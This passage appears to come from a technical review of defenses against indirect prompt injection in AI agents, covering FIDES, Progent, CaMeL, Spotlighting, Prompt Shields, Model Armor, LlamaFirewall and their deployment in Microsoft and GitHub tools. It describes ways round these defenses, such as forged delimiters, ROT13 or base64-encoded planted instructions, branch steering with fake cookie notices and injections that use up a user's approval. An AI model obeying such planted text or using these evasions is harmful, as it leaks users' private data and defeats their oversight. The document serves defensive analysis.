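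Costa and colleagues claim a property called explicit secrecy for these checks. Take any sequence of steps the agent might perform, and let *g* be its total effect on the stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets, and write =ₗ for "identical in everything public". Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, the steps never copy a secret into a public place. The definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of steps. A stronger property, noninterference, would cover this too, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as impractical because the agent essentially couldn't write anything public after reading something secret.

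### Progent: rules that can only tighten without approval

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, uses rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, instead of data labels. A rule might allow Slack messages only to one named person. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

The language model that writes the rules also proposes changes to them as the agent works. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account.

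| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting policy |
| The to-do list | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, automatic |
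| An email with a planted order to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the planted text fools the model | Expansion, needs approval |

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one didn't, so the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

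This guarantee contributed little to Progent's 1.0% attack success rate in the original AgentDojo tests. To imitate a careless user, the tests accepted every expansion automatically, which removed the protection of approval. The 1.0% therefore mainly shows how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Without policy updates, the rate was 2.5%. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the starting policy and every expansion, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who would refuse unrestricted payments and malicious addresses. Reviewing expansions may not take much work, since they made up only 6% of the updates.

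### What has to be correct

All three designs trust the user's request. If the user pastes a stranger's email into it, any instructions in that email count as the user's own.

FIDES also depends on correct labels, which were unusually easy to assign in its AgentDojo tests. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. With policy checks on, no real attack succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. (AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES, which the team examined and judged to be scoring errors or actions its policy permitted.) A company also has to work out who may read each document, and an email's sender and recipients are only an approximate list of its permitted readers if someone has since shared it more widely.

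Developers have to assign a policy to each tool, and that policy can be wrong even when the labels are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's handwritten policies are error-prone and that planted text could lead its update mechanism to relax them. The solver turns such a relaxation into a request for approval, but it can't determine whether the request is legitimate.

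Finally, the software that enforces the rules has to control every route to the outside world. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets out this and other conditions for agents that fix their plan in advance, with proofs checked in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that they couldn't tell apart using the imaginary one.

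Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever wording the attacker uses, if a monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The result requires that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't see when each step happens. If the monitor removes the tools later, the attack can run before they are gone. But an agent without its email tool can't reply to the email it has just read, and a monitor that blocks everything also meets the definition of relative security. Proofs of this kind therefore need a separate test of whether the agent can still do its work.

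The proofs also assume that the agent reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and that a new session erases what the model has read. An agent that runs its own unmonitored browser, or carries memories between sessions, breaks these assumptions. So does a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, if the system treats it as trusted. Progent has a similar gap when users add it to an existing product by routing the connections to the model and external tools through a proxy, because it then can't control tools built into the product.

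### Attacks that remain possible

An attacker may not need the agent to take a forbidden action. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text makes a travel assistant tell the user that a particular place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't block this, because the text changes neither the agent's actions nor who sees private data. But FIDES keeps the untrusted label on the text, so an application could warn the user or hide the text. Progent doesn't check the agent's answers at all. The Progent paper also excludes attacks that persuade the agent to choose one legitimate product over another, and its AgentDojo tests leave out two such attacks.

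The FIDES guarantee does not cover side channels, which leak information through features such as timing or the size of network traffic. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may also infer something about the secrets that influenced those choices.

Attackers can exploit approvals that are too broad. In an example from Dongol, an agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply. The approval permits one outgoing message but doesn't specify its contents. A planted instruction causes the agent to send Alice's private data, which uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks her actual reply. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this leak. Even then, an attacker who can see when messages are sent may be able to tell whether the private data matches the approved reply, because the injected message would then go out one step early.

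### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop may be much larger in some applications. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the Banking suite, turning on its policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed.

Costa and colleagues published separate results for FIDES with and without policy checks. The table gives unweighted averages of their clean utility figures across AgentDojo's four suites.

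| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline gains, 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, are in percentage points and measured against an ordinary agent under the same checks. Compared with an undefended agent, FIDES lost about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Much of the GPT-4o loss came from the model's trouble with hidden variables, which it sometimes mixed up or failed to use. The o1 model handled them far better and lost only about 6 points before the checks were turned on, so most of its loss came from the checks. Better models can therefore recover some of the loss, but they can't complete a task if the policy forbids a step it needs.

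*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the FIDES developers, argues that such comparisons are unfair. It defines TCR@*k* as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals per task. Papers on system-level defenses usually report TCR@0 for their own agent, which gets no human help, but compare it with an undefended agent that takes every action freely, as if a person had approved them all. Real coding agents often stop for permission before a consequential action, so an agent that can prove some actions safe may save its user work even if it completes fewer tasks alone. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

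### When the next step depends on untrusted content

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same series of tool calls and the same final answer would complete it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, while creating a calendar entry only if one of those emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent. They classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent. These tasks make up 5% of the Workspace suite but more than 40% of Banking and Slack, which helps explain the heavy losses in Banking.

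Labels aren't enough for a task such as working through an emailed to-do list, because a genuine item and one an attacker has added are both "untrusted". CaMeL's planner can write branches for outcomes it expects, but it can't add a step that it learns about only during the task, as CaMeL's results on AgentDyn showed.

FIDES can handle some of these cases by limiting what the planner sees. For the meeting request, the quarantined model returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting details into a variable for the calendar tool. A yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy may accept it even though it came from an untrusted email. An attacker could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them. Garby and colleagues object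 that when a system makes such exceptions, nobody can tell from a given run whether the system let through a harmless value or a leak.

Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner writes a program in advance with branches for many possible screens. A separate vision model identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

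It also remained open to an attack the team calls branch steering. An attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the vision model gives the location of the fake one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site without the attacker adding any step to the plan. Data policies offer little help because a click at a screen position has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

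Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid steps that need the user's approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes that data trusted. For an email with ten to-do items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. These results come from runs without attacks and assume that the user would approve the actions. If an attacker had added one of the ten items, a user who endorsed the email without noticing would have authorized that action too.

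## Text marking, detectors and model training in named products

Developers can add text marking or a detector to an existing agent without redesigning it, and a model trained to resist injections needs no change to the agent. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each documented at least one of these defenses in a named product. They often say whether a defense runs by default, but rarely report how many attacks it stops in the product.

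### What Spotlighting does to a document, and what it costs

Microsoft's Spotlighting has the clearest path from paper to product. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to forget all earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. The models had to summarize the documents or answer questions about them, and an attack counted only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. Without a defense, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded roughly 50% to 60% of the time in the summarizing task. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Spotlighting keeps the warning but also changes the document, in one of three ways:

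| Mode | Change to the document | ASR, summaries (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | ASR, questions (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Markers before and after the text | about 30% | not given | Attackers can forge the markers |
| Datamarking | A special character in place of each space | 3.1% | 8.0% | Unsuitable for some text, such as code |
| Encoding | The whole text in base64 | 0.0% | 1.8% | Weaker models misread the text, and the input grows |

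Delimiting is the simplest mode, but an attacker who learns the closing marker can put it in the document, and everything after it appears to be outside the untrusted block. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against this mode.

Datamarking turns "In this manner" into "In^this^manner", so the marks appear throughout the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on four standard language tests with marked text as with ordinary text. An attacker can avoid the marks by writing without spaces, so Hines and colleagues recommend placing them at random points between tokens. They also recommend choosing a new marker for every request. The chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N* is 1/*N*^*k*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

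Encoding produced the lowest attack rates, but the model has to decode the text before using it. GPT-4 did this consistently, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on its ordinary tasks. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, also has a weakness that Base64 doesn't. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so an attacker can plant a command already encoded in ROT13 and the defense will make it readable.

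The paper's main result is a drop in attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding brought the rate that low, and this model handled encoded text badly. The test also used one simple kind of attack, and the models had no tools, so the results are little evidence of how well the defense would protect agents.

Hines and colleagues designed the changes as a constant reminder of where the text came from, but they concede that they don't clearly understand why Spotlighting helps. Google tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, and that it would probably work poorly in some languages. If so, the marks do more to protect against particular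 wordings than to make the model treat a source as untrusted. This would fit the later results of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive search almost always got past Spotlighting.

### Spotlighting in Azure and Chrome

Microsoft announced Spotlighting to developers on March 28, 2024, the same month the paper appeared, in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024). The announcement also introduced Prompt Shields, a detector that customers could call, in public preview. Spotlighting was a prompting technique that developers would have to build into their own applications. The announcement covered delimiting and datamarking, and presented delimiters as a natural starting point, although the paper recommended against relying on them.

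More than a year later, at its Build conference in May 2025, Microsoft announced Spotlighting as a feature that customers could switch on in Prompt Shields. Microsoft's documentation still labels it a preview. It is off by default, uses only base64, and works only with models that developers call through the Chat Completions API. Microsoft doesn't charge for the feature itself, but encoded documents use more tokens, and a large one may no longer fit in the model's input. The model also sometimes mentions in its answer that a document was in base64, which would puzzle users who don't know about the encoding.

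Microsoft's announcement of the preview repeats the paper's figures, which were measured on 2023 models with a keyword attack, and gives no new measurements for the Azure feature. Its sample code also seems inconsistent with the paper. The code sends a document to the service and receives a list of suspicious sentences, each with a risk level and a reason. That is a detector's output, whereas the paper's technique only transforms text and does not classify it. The name "Spotlighting" in a product description is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism in use.

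Google has gone further than Microsoft, which invented spotlighting, in naming a product that uses it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the browser's Gemini agent uses "techniques like spotlighting" to make the model prioritize the user's instructions over those on a web page. But Parker doesn't specify the mode of spotlighting or give attack rates with and without it.

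Google (2026) recommends that developers of browser agents use delimiters for low-risk content and base64 for high-risk content, and estimates that base64 adds about 33% more text and tokens. The text grows by a third because base64 uses four characters for every three bytes. The number of tokens may rise by more, because tokenizers represent common words efficiently but split random-looking strings into short pieces. The guidance doesn't establish that Chrome itself uses base64.

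### Detectors, and who has to turn them on

More products use detectors than Spotlighting, but customers often have to turn the detectors on. The table covers the detectors that Microsoft, Google and Meta describe.

| Detector | Where it runs | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields for documents | Customers' own applications on Azure | No |
| Injection classifiers | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Built in |
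| Prompt Injection Protection | Incoming mail in Defender for Office 365 | Yes, for eligible customers |
| Content classifiers | Gemini in Google Workspace | Built in |
| Page classifier | Gemini agent in Chrome | Built in |
| Model Armor | Gemini Enterprise | No |
| LlamaFirewall | "In production at Meta", no product named | Not stated |

Azure's Prompt Shields has one part for direct attacks by users and another for attacks hidden in documents. The prose in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes prompt shields as on by default, but its table lists the direct shield as on and the indirect one as off. Microsoft's published default safety policies also include user attacks but not document attacks. If a company builds an email agent on Azure and keeps the standard settings, Prompt Shields therefore checks employees' prompts for attacks but doesn't check the emails that outsiders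 send.

Microsoft says that developers who switch on the document shield in the Chat Completions API also have to put tags around each document so that the service can tell it apart from the user's request. They then choose whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to the response. Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check on each result, would take one to two seconds longer.

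Microsoft documents the use of injection classifiers at several points in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for working with a company's emails, files and meetings. This meets the standard for use in a named product. Microsoft doesn't say whether these classifiers are the same ones it sells as Prompt Shields, and it doesn't mention Spotlighting in its account of Copilot's defenses.

In 2026 Microsoft also began looking for injections before an email reaches the mailbox. According to a Microsoft notice to customers, Defender for Office 365, its email security service, classes such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. Customers need the right license but don't have to do anything else. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that companies without the service's Plan 2 can instead use a data-loss rule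 that stops Copilot from using external email. The rule also covers messages that arrived before the company created it and doesn't have to recognize attacks, but it prevents Copilot from helping with mail from customers or suppliers.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar filtering inside Gemini for Workspace, the company's suite of office applications. Google was rolling out classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the emails and files Gemini retrieves for a request. Gemini drops the items that contain such instructions and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if every item contains them. Dropping only those items preserves more of the user's work than rejecting the whole request, though a false alarm can leave a gap in a summary.

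*Model Armor* is Google's prompt injection detector for customers, and it also screens for hate speech, personal data and malicious links. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting with a medium threshold for prompt injection, but a high one for Gemini Enterprise, the company's workplace assistant, to avoid false positives. The high threshold is the least sensitive of the three settings because the detector must be almost certain before it flags anything. Google also recommends an initial period in which the detector only logs what it would have blocked.

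Model Armor costs nothing extra in Gemini Enterprise, but administrators have to turn it on. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* describes checks on the user's prompts, documents the user attaches and the assistant's answers. It doesn't mention checks on material the assistant finds for itself, which carries many indirect injections. If Model Armor stops working, Gemini Enterprise can either refuse all requests or let them through unchecked. Administrators choose between the two, and refusal is the default for customers who configure it through the API.

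Model Armor scans each prompt and response separately, so it can't detect an attack spread over several turns. It also doesn't decode base64. Developers who follow Google's advice to use both Model Armor and base64 marking must therefore scan text before encoding it. An attacker can exploit the same limit by planting instructions in base64, if the agent's model decodes and follows them.

### Meta's detectors: a release and a claim of internal use

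*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines three of Meta's detectors in one open-source system. Prompt Guard 2 classifies text as harmless or malicious. Alignment Checks uses a language model to check the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's task. CodeShield looks for insecure code that the agent has written.

The LlamaFirewall abstract states that the system "is utilized in production at Meta", which reports actual use and not only a code release. But it doesn't name a product or say which of the system's three parts run in production, and it calls Alignment Checks experimental. As with Microsoft's statement that it uses Spotlighting internally, outsiders can't connect the claim to an agent they could test.

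Prompt Guard 2 is a small detector, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters, and reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. Splitting increases the risk of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of triggering at least one alarm. An attack split between two pieces may also be harder to recognize.

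The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped it from the second version because the aim proved "too broad to be useful" (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*). Ordinary documents contain many instructions, such as "reply by Friday", that are dangerous only in certain contexts. A detector that focuses on openly malicious wording will probably raise fewer false alarms, but it will also miss a polite request to send a file to the wrong person. This may be one reason Prompt Guard hardly reduced the success of even static attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Meta recommends further training on each application's own data.

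Outside use is even harder to establish. A listing for the first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, shows about 4.5 million downloads, even though Meta tells developers to move to the second version. Automated systems may download the same file many times, and researchers download detectors for experiments, so the count doesn't show how many products use it. There is firmer evidence of availability in Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Groq, which runs models for other developers, offers the detector as a preview at three cents per million tokens, so cost is unlikely to be what keeps developers from using it.

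### Training the model to rank its instructions

OpenAI's best-known training method against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). It ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. The model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had not seen them when they conflict.

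Wallace and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the model should ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. That works for summarizing a page, but not for an agent that must follow a bank's verification notice or work through an emailed to-do list.

OpenAI announced in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was the first model to use the method, which makes it a documented deployment. The model was still vulnerable as an agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded more than half the time against GPT-4o mini with no added defense. There is no version of GPT-4o mini without the training to compare, so the result doesn't show whether the training helped.

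Google also trains its models on attacks and says this has reduced attack success rates in Workspace. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the training doesn't make Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures for either claim. Anthropic's results for Claude in Chrome are more informative because they include a success rate for attacks on the trained model without the added safeguards. However, that rate doesn't isolate the effect of the injection training, because Claude Opus 5 also differs from earlier models in other ways.

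Training does not guarantee resistance in a current product either. In its safety report for Muse Spark, the model released to run the Meta AI assistant, Meta acknowledges that the model is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injection when it acts as an agent. Meta adds that many competing models have the same weakness.

### Closing the exits

The ordinary software around the model can stop a leak after the other defenses have failed, though it attracts less attention than papers on marking and detection. The simplest example is image blocking. Google reports that Gemini in Workspace doesn't display images from outside addresses, so an injection can't use one to leak data. Gemini also replaces suspicious links in its answers with "suspicious link removed". That check relies partly on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, so it may miss an address that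 the attacker has just registered.

Chrome restricts the addresses that its agent can open. Parker explains that if the model writes an address itself, a fixed check allows it only if the address is already known and public. An address containing a customer's account number would normally be new, so the check would reject it. An attacker might still extract a little information through the agent's choice of address. If the attacker controls 1,024 known pages and can see which one the agent visits, that choice reveals ten bits.

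Microsoft has similarly removed unneeded ways for data to leave Copilot. It also limits Copilot to data that the user already has permission to see. This protects other people's files but not the user's own, and Copilot can still reach a lot of data when the user is an executive. Microsoft says companies can narrow this access further with sensitivity labels that control which files Copilot may use, and policies that stop it from summarizing certain labeled files.

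Meta's Agents Rule of Two recommends that an agent not do all three of the following without human supervision: read untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. In one of Meta's examples, a web-browsing agent has to read unknown pages and send requests to arbitrary addresses, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in sessions and has little access to private information. An attacker may still take over this agent through an injection, but could steal much less.

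User confirmation is the last safeguard in most of these products. Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Gemini asks before it deletes calendar events. Chrome's agent must ask before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model has no access to. Parker writes that the agent also tries to pause before purchases and messages. For those actions, a model may have to identify the step as sensitive, and if it fails to, the user is not asked to confirm.

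In Workspace, a central policy engine holds the rules for confirmations, links and sequences of tool calls. Gavish's reason for keeping these controls alongside the trained ones is that Google can respond to a new attack faster by changing a setting than by retraining a model. Such a quick fix may be a text pattern that matches the reported attack, which an attacker can evade by rewording the attack. The retrained classifier then has to catch the reworded versions.

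### Why outsiders can't isolate one layer

In a product such as Chrome, Spotlighting is one of at least six defenses. The model is also trained on known attacks, a classifier checks each page, a second model reviews proposed actions, and fixed rules limit which sites and addresses the agent can use. When an attack on the browser fails, outsiders usually can't tell which defense stopped it.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose attacks get past the model's own resistance with probability *m*, past a detector with probability *d*, and past the outer controls with probability *c*. If the layers fail independently, the success rate for the whole product is

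*p* = *m* × *d* × *c*.

An attack success rate of 1% could mean that the model stops 99% of attacks and the detector and outer controls stop none, or that the model and the detector each stop 90% and the outer controls stop none. Removing the detector would not change the rate in the first case but would raise it to 10% in the second. In practice the layers don't fail independently, so even testing each one separately wouldn't give a reliable combined rate.

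The company itself can measure what each layer contributes by switching layers off. Google does this for Workspace by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defense, according to Gavish, but it hasn't published the resulting rates there. The only success rate in Google's 2025 account is that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which doesn't measure how well it stops prompt injection. A full test would also take a lot of work. That account lists five defenses on top of the trained model, and six components that can each be on or off make 2^6, or 64, combinations.

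Vague reports of success also don't show which defense worked. Microsoft says that some reported attacks on Copilot no longer work. The cause could be a better classifier, a new model, a blocked link or a change unrelated to security. Gemini's warnings to users reveal slightly more, because they show that a defense removed an answer, but they don't identify the defense.

Anthropic's comparison for Claude in Chrome separates the effect of the model from the combined effect of the added safeguards. It shows that the safeguards stopped the remaining attacks in that test, but not whether the detectors or the action classifier stopped more of them.

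Outsiders can test these defenses better in Azure, where customers can switch Spotlighting and the document shield on or off for an agent they have built. They can run the same adaptive attacks on each configuration and count the successful attacks and completed tasks. This would show what each layer contributes to that agent. The same test can't be run on Copilot or Chrome, where users have no such switches.

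## Information-flow control and action checking in shipped software

Two of the designs with formal claims have influenced software that is now available. Microsoft built FIDES into its developer toolkit, and GitHub uses labels similar to those in FIDES in its own tools. Google says CaMeL partly inspired a safeguard in Chrome's agent, but the safeguard relies on a model's judgment, whereas CaMeL relies on an interpreter.

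### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

Costa and colleagues published the FIDES paper in May 2025. On May 20, 2026, Microsoft announced that its Agent Framework included FIDES, starting with version 1.3.0 of the core Python package. Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and its documentation lists it as Python-only, with a .NET version to follow. To use it, developers have to add a configuration object to their agent.

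The announcement uses the agent that sorts bug reports as its example. In the sample code, the developer restricts two of the agent's four tools. The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, and the tool that writes files will not run once the conversation contains untrusted content. FIDES keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after every tool result.

| Step | Label on the result | Label on the conversation | Decision |
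|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read .env | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post the contents as a comment | | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because the tool accepts only public data |
| Write to a file instead | | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because the tool refuses untrusted content |

The private label blocks the comment. According to one sentence in the announcement, the comment is also blocked because FIDES refuses to post comments while any untrusted content is present, but the sample code doesn't set that rule. The rule would prevent the agent from doing part of its job, which is to comment on reports it has read. Without the rule, a stranger may still get the agent to post a misleading comment if the agent hasn't read anything private.

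The sample settings also block some legitimate work. Microsoft gives the agent a file reader so it can quote relevant source code, but the sample labels every file private. Once the agent opens any file, it needs approval to post a public comment, even to quote public code.

In this example, the main model reads the attack text because the developer has switched off a default FIDES setting that hides untrusted results in variables, as in the paper. Hiding them adds model calls and makes the agent work from summaries. The developer must also supply the quarantined model that reads the hidden contents. If none is configured, the function that should query it returns placeholder text.

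### What changed between the paper and the toolkit

In the paper, a confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The toolkit instead has three built-in levels: public, private and user identity, which covers things like passwords and personal details. Levels are simpler to assign, but they can't express the paper's rule for the sales figures that Priya emailed to Alex. Priya's email and Marco's are both private. If the developer lets the email tool send private data, the agent can send the figures to Marco. If the tool accepts only public data, the agent needs approval to answer anyone once it has read a private email.

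Explicit requests also face stricter limits in the toolkit than in the paper's tests. In the tests, Alex could tell the agent to share something private as long as the agent hadn't read untrusted text. The toolkit applies its confidentiality limit even when the conversation contains nothing untrusted, so if Alex asks the agent to post a private file publicly, FIDES stops the call or asks for approval.

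Microsoft's announcement and documentation differ on how FIDES treats a tool that a developer forgot to label. According to the announcement, FIDES treats the tool's results as trusted and public. An unlabeled web reader could then bring in an attacker's text without making the conversation untrusted, and the file-writing tool would still run. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed, meaning that a mistake blocks an action instead of causing a leak.

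That description applies only to the integrity label. If the forgotten tool looks up customer records, FIDES labels the records public under either default, so the comment tool would accept them. According to the documentation, developers can change both defaults. They would do well to set them explicitly and to label every tool that can read private data.

One untrusted result marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that result from the conversation. The bug-report agent has a file-writing tool for fixing obvious typos, but fixing one that a stranger has just reported would break the rule. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when old text leaves the conversation.

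FIDES blocks violations by default, but developers can have it request a person's approval instead, as the sample does. The request names the tool and the label that caused the violation, but doesn't show the full reasoning behind the label. Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems in low-trust settings, and approval requests for interactive use and testing.

Developers can also run FIDES with enforcement off, so that it tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft suggests doing this to find false alarms before turning enforcement on. A company could therefore truthfully say its agent runs FIDES even if FIDES isn't blocking any attacks.

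The paper's definition of explicit secrecy describes an idealized agent, and the toolkit's code has to preserve labels in situations the definition leaves out. For instance, applications save conversations and reload them later, sometimes from a model provider's server. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, records repairs in three consecutive Python versions:

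| Version | Date | Changes to FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | October 30, 2026 | Keeps each quarantined model within the configuration that owns it |
| 1.25 | November 7, 2026 | Blocks calls when a tool's policy is invalid; reveals hidden values only after the policy check |
| 1.26 | November 13, 2026 | Treats reloaded messages without labels cautiously; ties approvals to the exact stored call; rejects altered conversation histories |

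The fixes show that Microsoft maintains this code, unlike the tutorial notebook that accompanied the paper. They also suggest that earlier versions had gaps, for example with reloaded conversations. Version 1.26 adds an optional feature, also marked experimental, that lets applications label messages from sources such as memory. The release notes from October 15 to November 13 don't announce a new default label or an end to FIDES's experimental status.

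Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives attack success rates or task completion rates for the toolkit. The paper's AgentDojo results are a poor substitute, because the agents tested in the paper used different labels and rules.

### Labels in Copilot CLI and GitHub's MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that reads GitHub issues, and the agent's software calls them as a client. For information-flow control, the server has to label its results and the client has to check those labels before it makes the next call.

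Microsoft worked with GitHub on both attaching and checking labels. GitHub's MCP server attaches labels if the client requests them through a configuration header. The GitHub Copilot CLI client checks labels if the user starts it with the setting FIDES_IFC=true. It keeps a label for the conversation, as Agent Framework does, and shows the user a dialog when a call breaks a rule.

Microsoft's main example is an attack that researchers had demonstrated on agents connected to the GitHub MCP server, in which a public issue contains instructions to copy material from a private repository. With the setting on, Copilot CLI requires review before the agent posts to a public place from a conversation that contains both untrusted and private content. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can work without interruption. But the rules cover only some of the GitHub server's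 tools, and Copilot CLI doesn't yet support labels for other MCP servers, so a user who also connects a chat service can't rely on this check for messages sent there.

The server's labels don't block anything by themselves, so a client that ignores them gets no protection. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), an index page for the code that defines the labels, dates version 1.0.5 to May 18, 2026, and notes that the enforcement engine is in a separate service.

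Even a simple label can be hard to get right. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) proposed code to label search results that come from several repositories. The first version labeled the whole set public if any result was public. A search that returned one public issue and one private issue would have been labeled public, and a rule against leaking private data would have let the private issue through.

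The tests didn't catch the mistake because they were written with the same wrong answer, and no proof about how FIDES combines labels would have caught it either. GitHub's automated reviewer raised three other problems but not this one. A human reviewer then pointed out that a reader needs permission for every private repository in the results, and the developer reversed the rule before merging the code on May 13, 2026.

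Exact reader lists also take time to compile. The developer estimated that a search with 30 results from 30 private repositories would need 60 extra requests to GitHub, two per repository. According to pkg.go.dev, later code uses a single "private" marker, and the client looks up the permitted readers when data is about to be sent out. The whole search result still gets one label, because once the items are together in the agent's conversation, the agent can copy any of them anywhere.

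For servers that don't supply labels, Microsoft has released an experimental gateway that sits between the server and the agent. It supports reader lists and is closer to the paper than Agent Framework, which uses three levels. Its sample policy for Microsoft Teams allows a message if the conversation is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the contents. Otherwise, the gateway prompts the user and names the people who would gain access. To add a server, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy.

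### A trust filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as automated jobs in a repository, labels content by trust level before the agent reads it. A gateway checks each issue, comment or file and removes those below a minimum trust level. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the method as a form of information-flow control and names FIDES as a similar approach.

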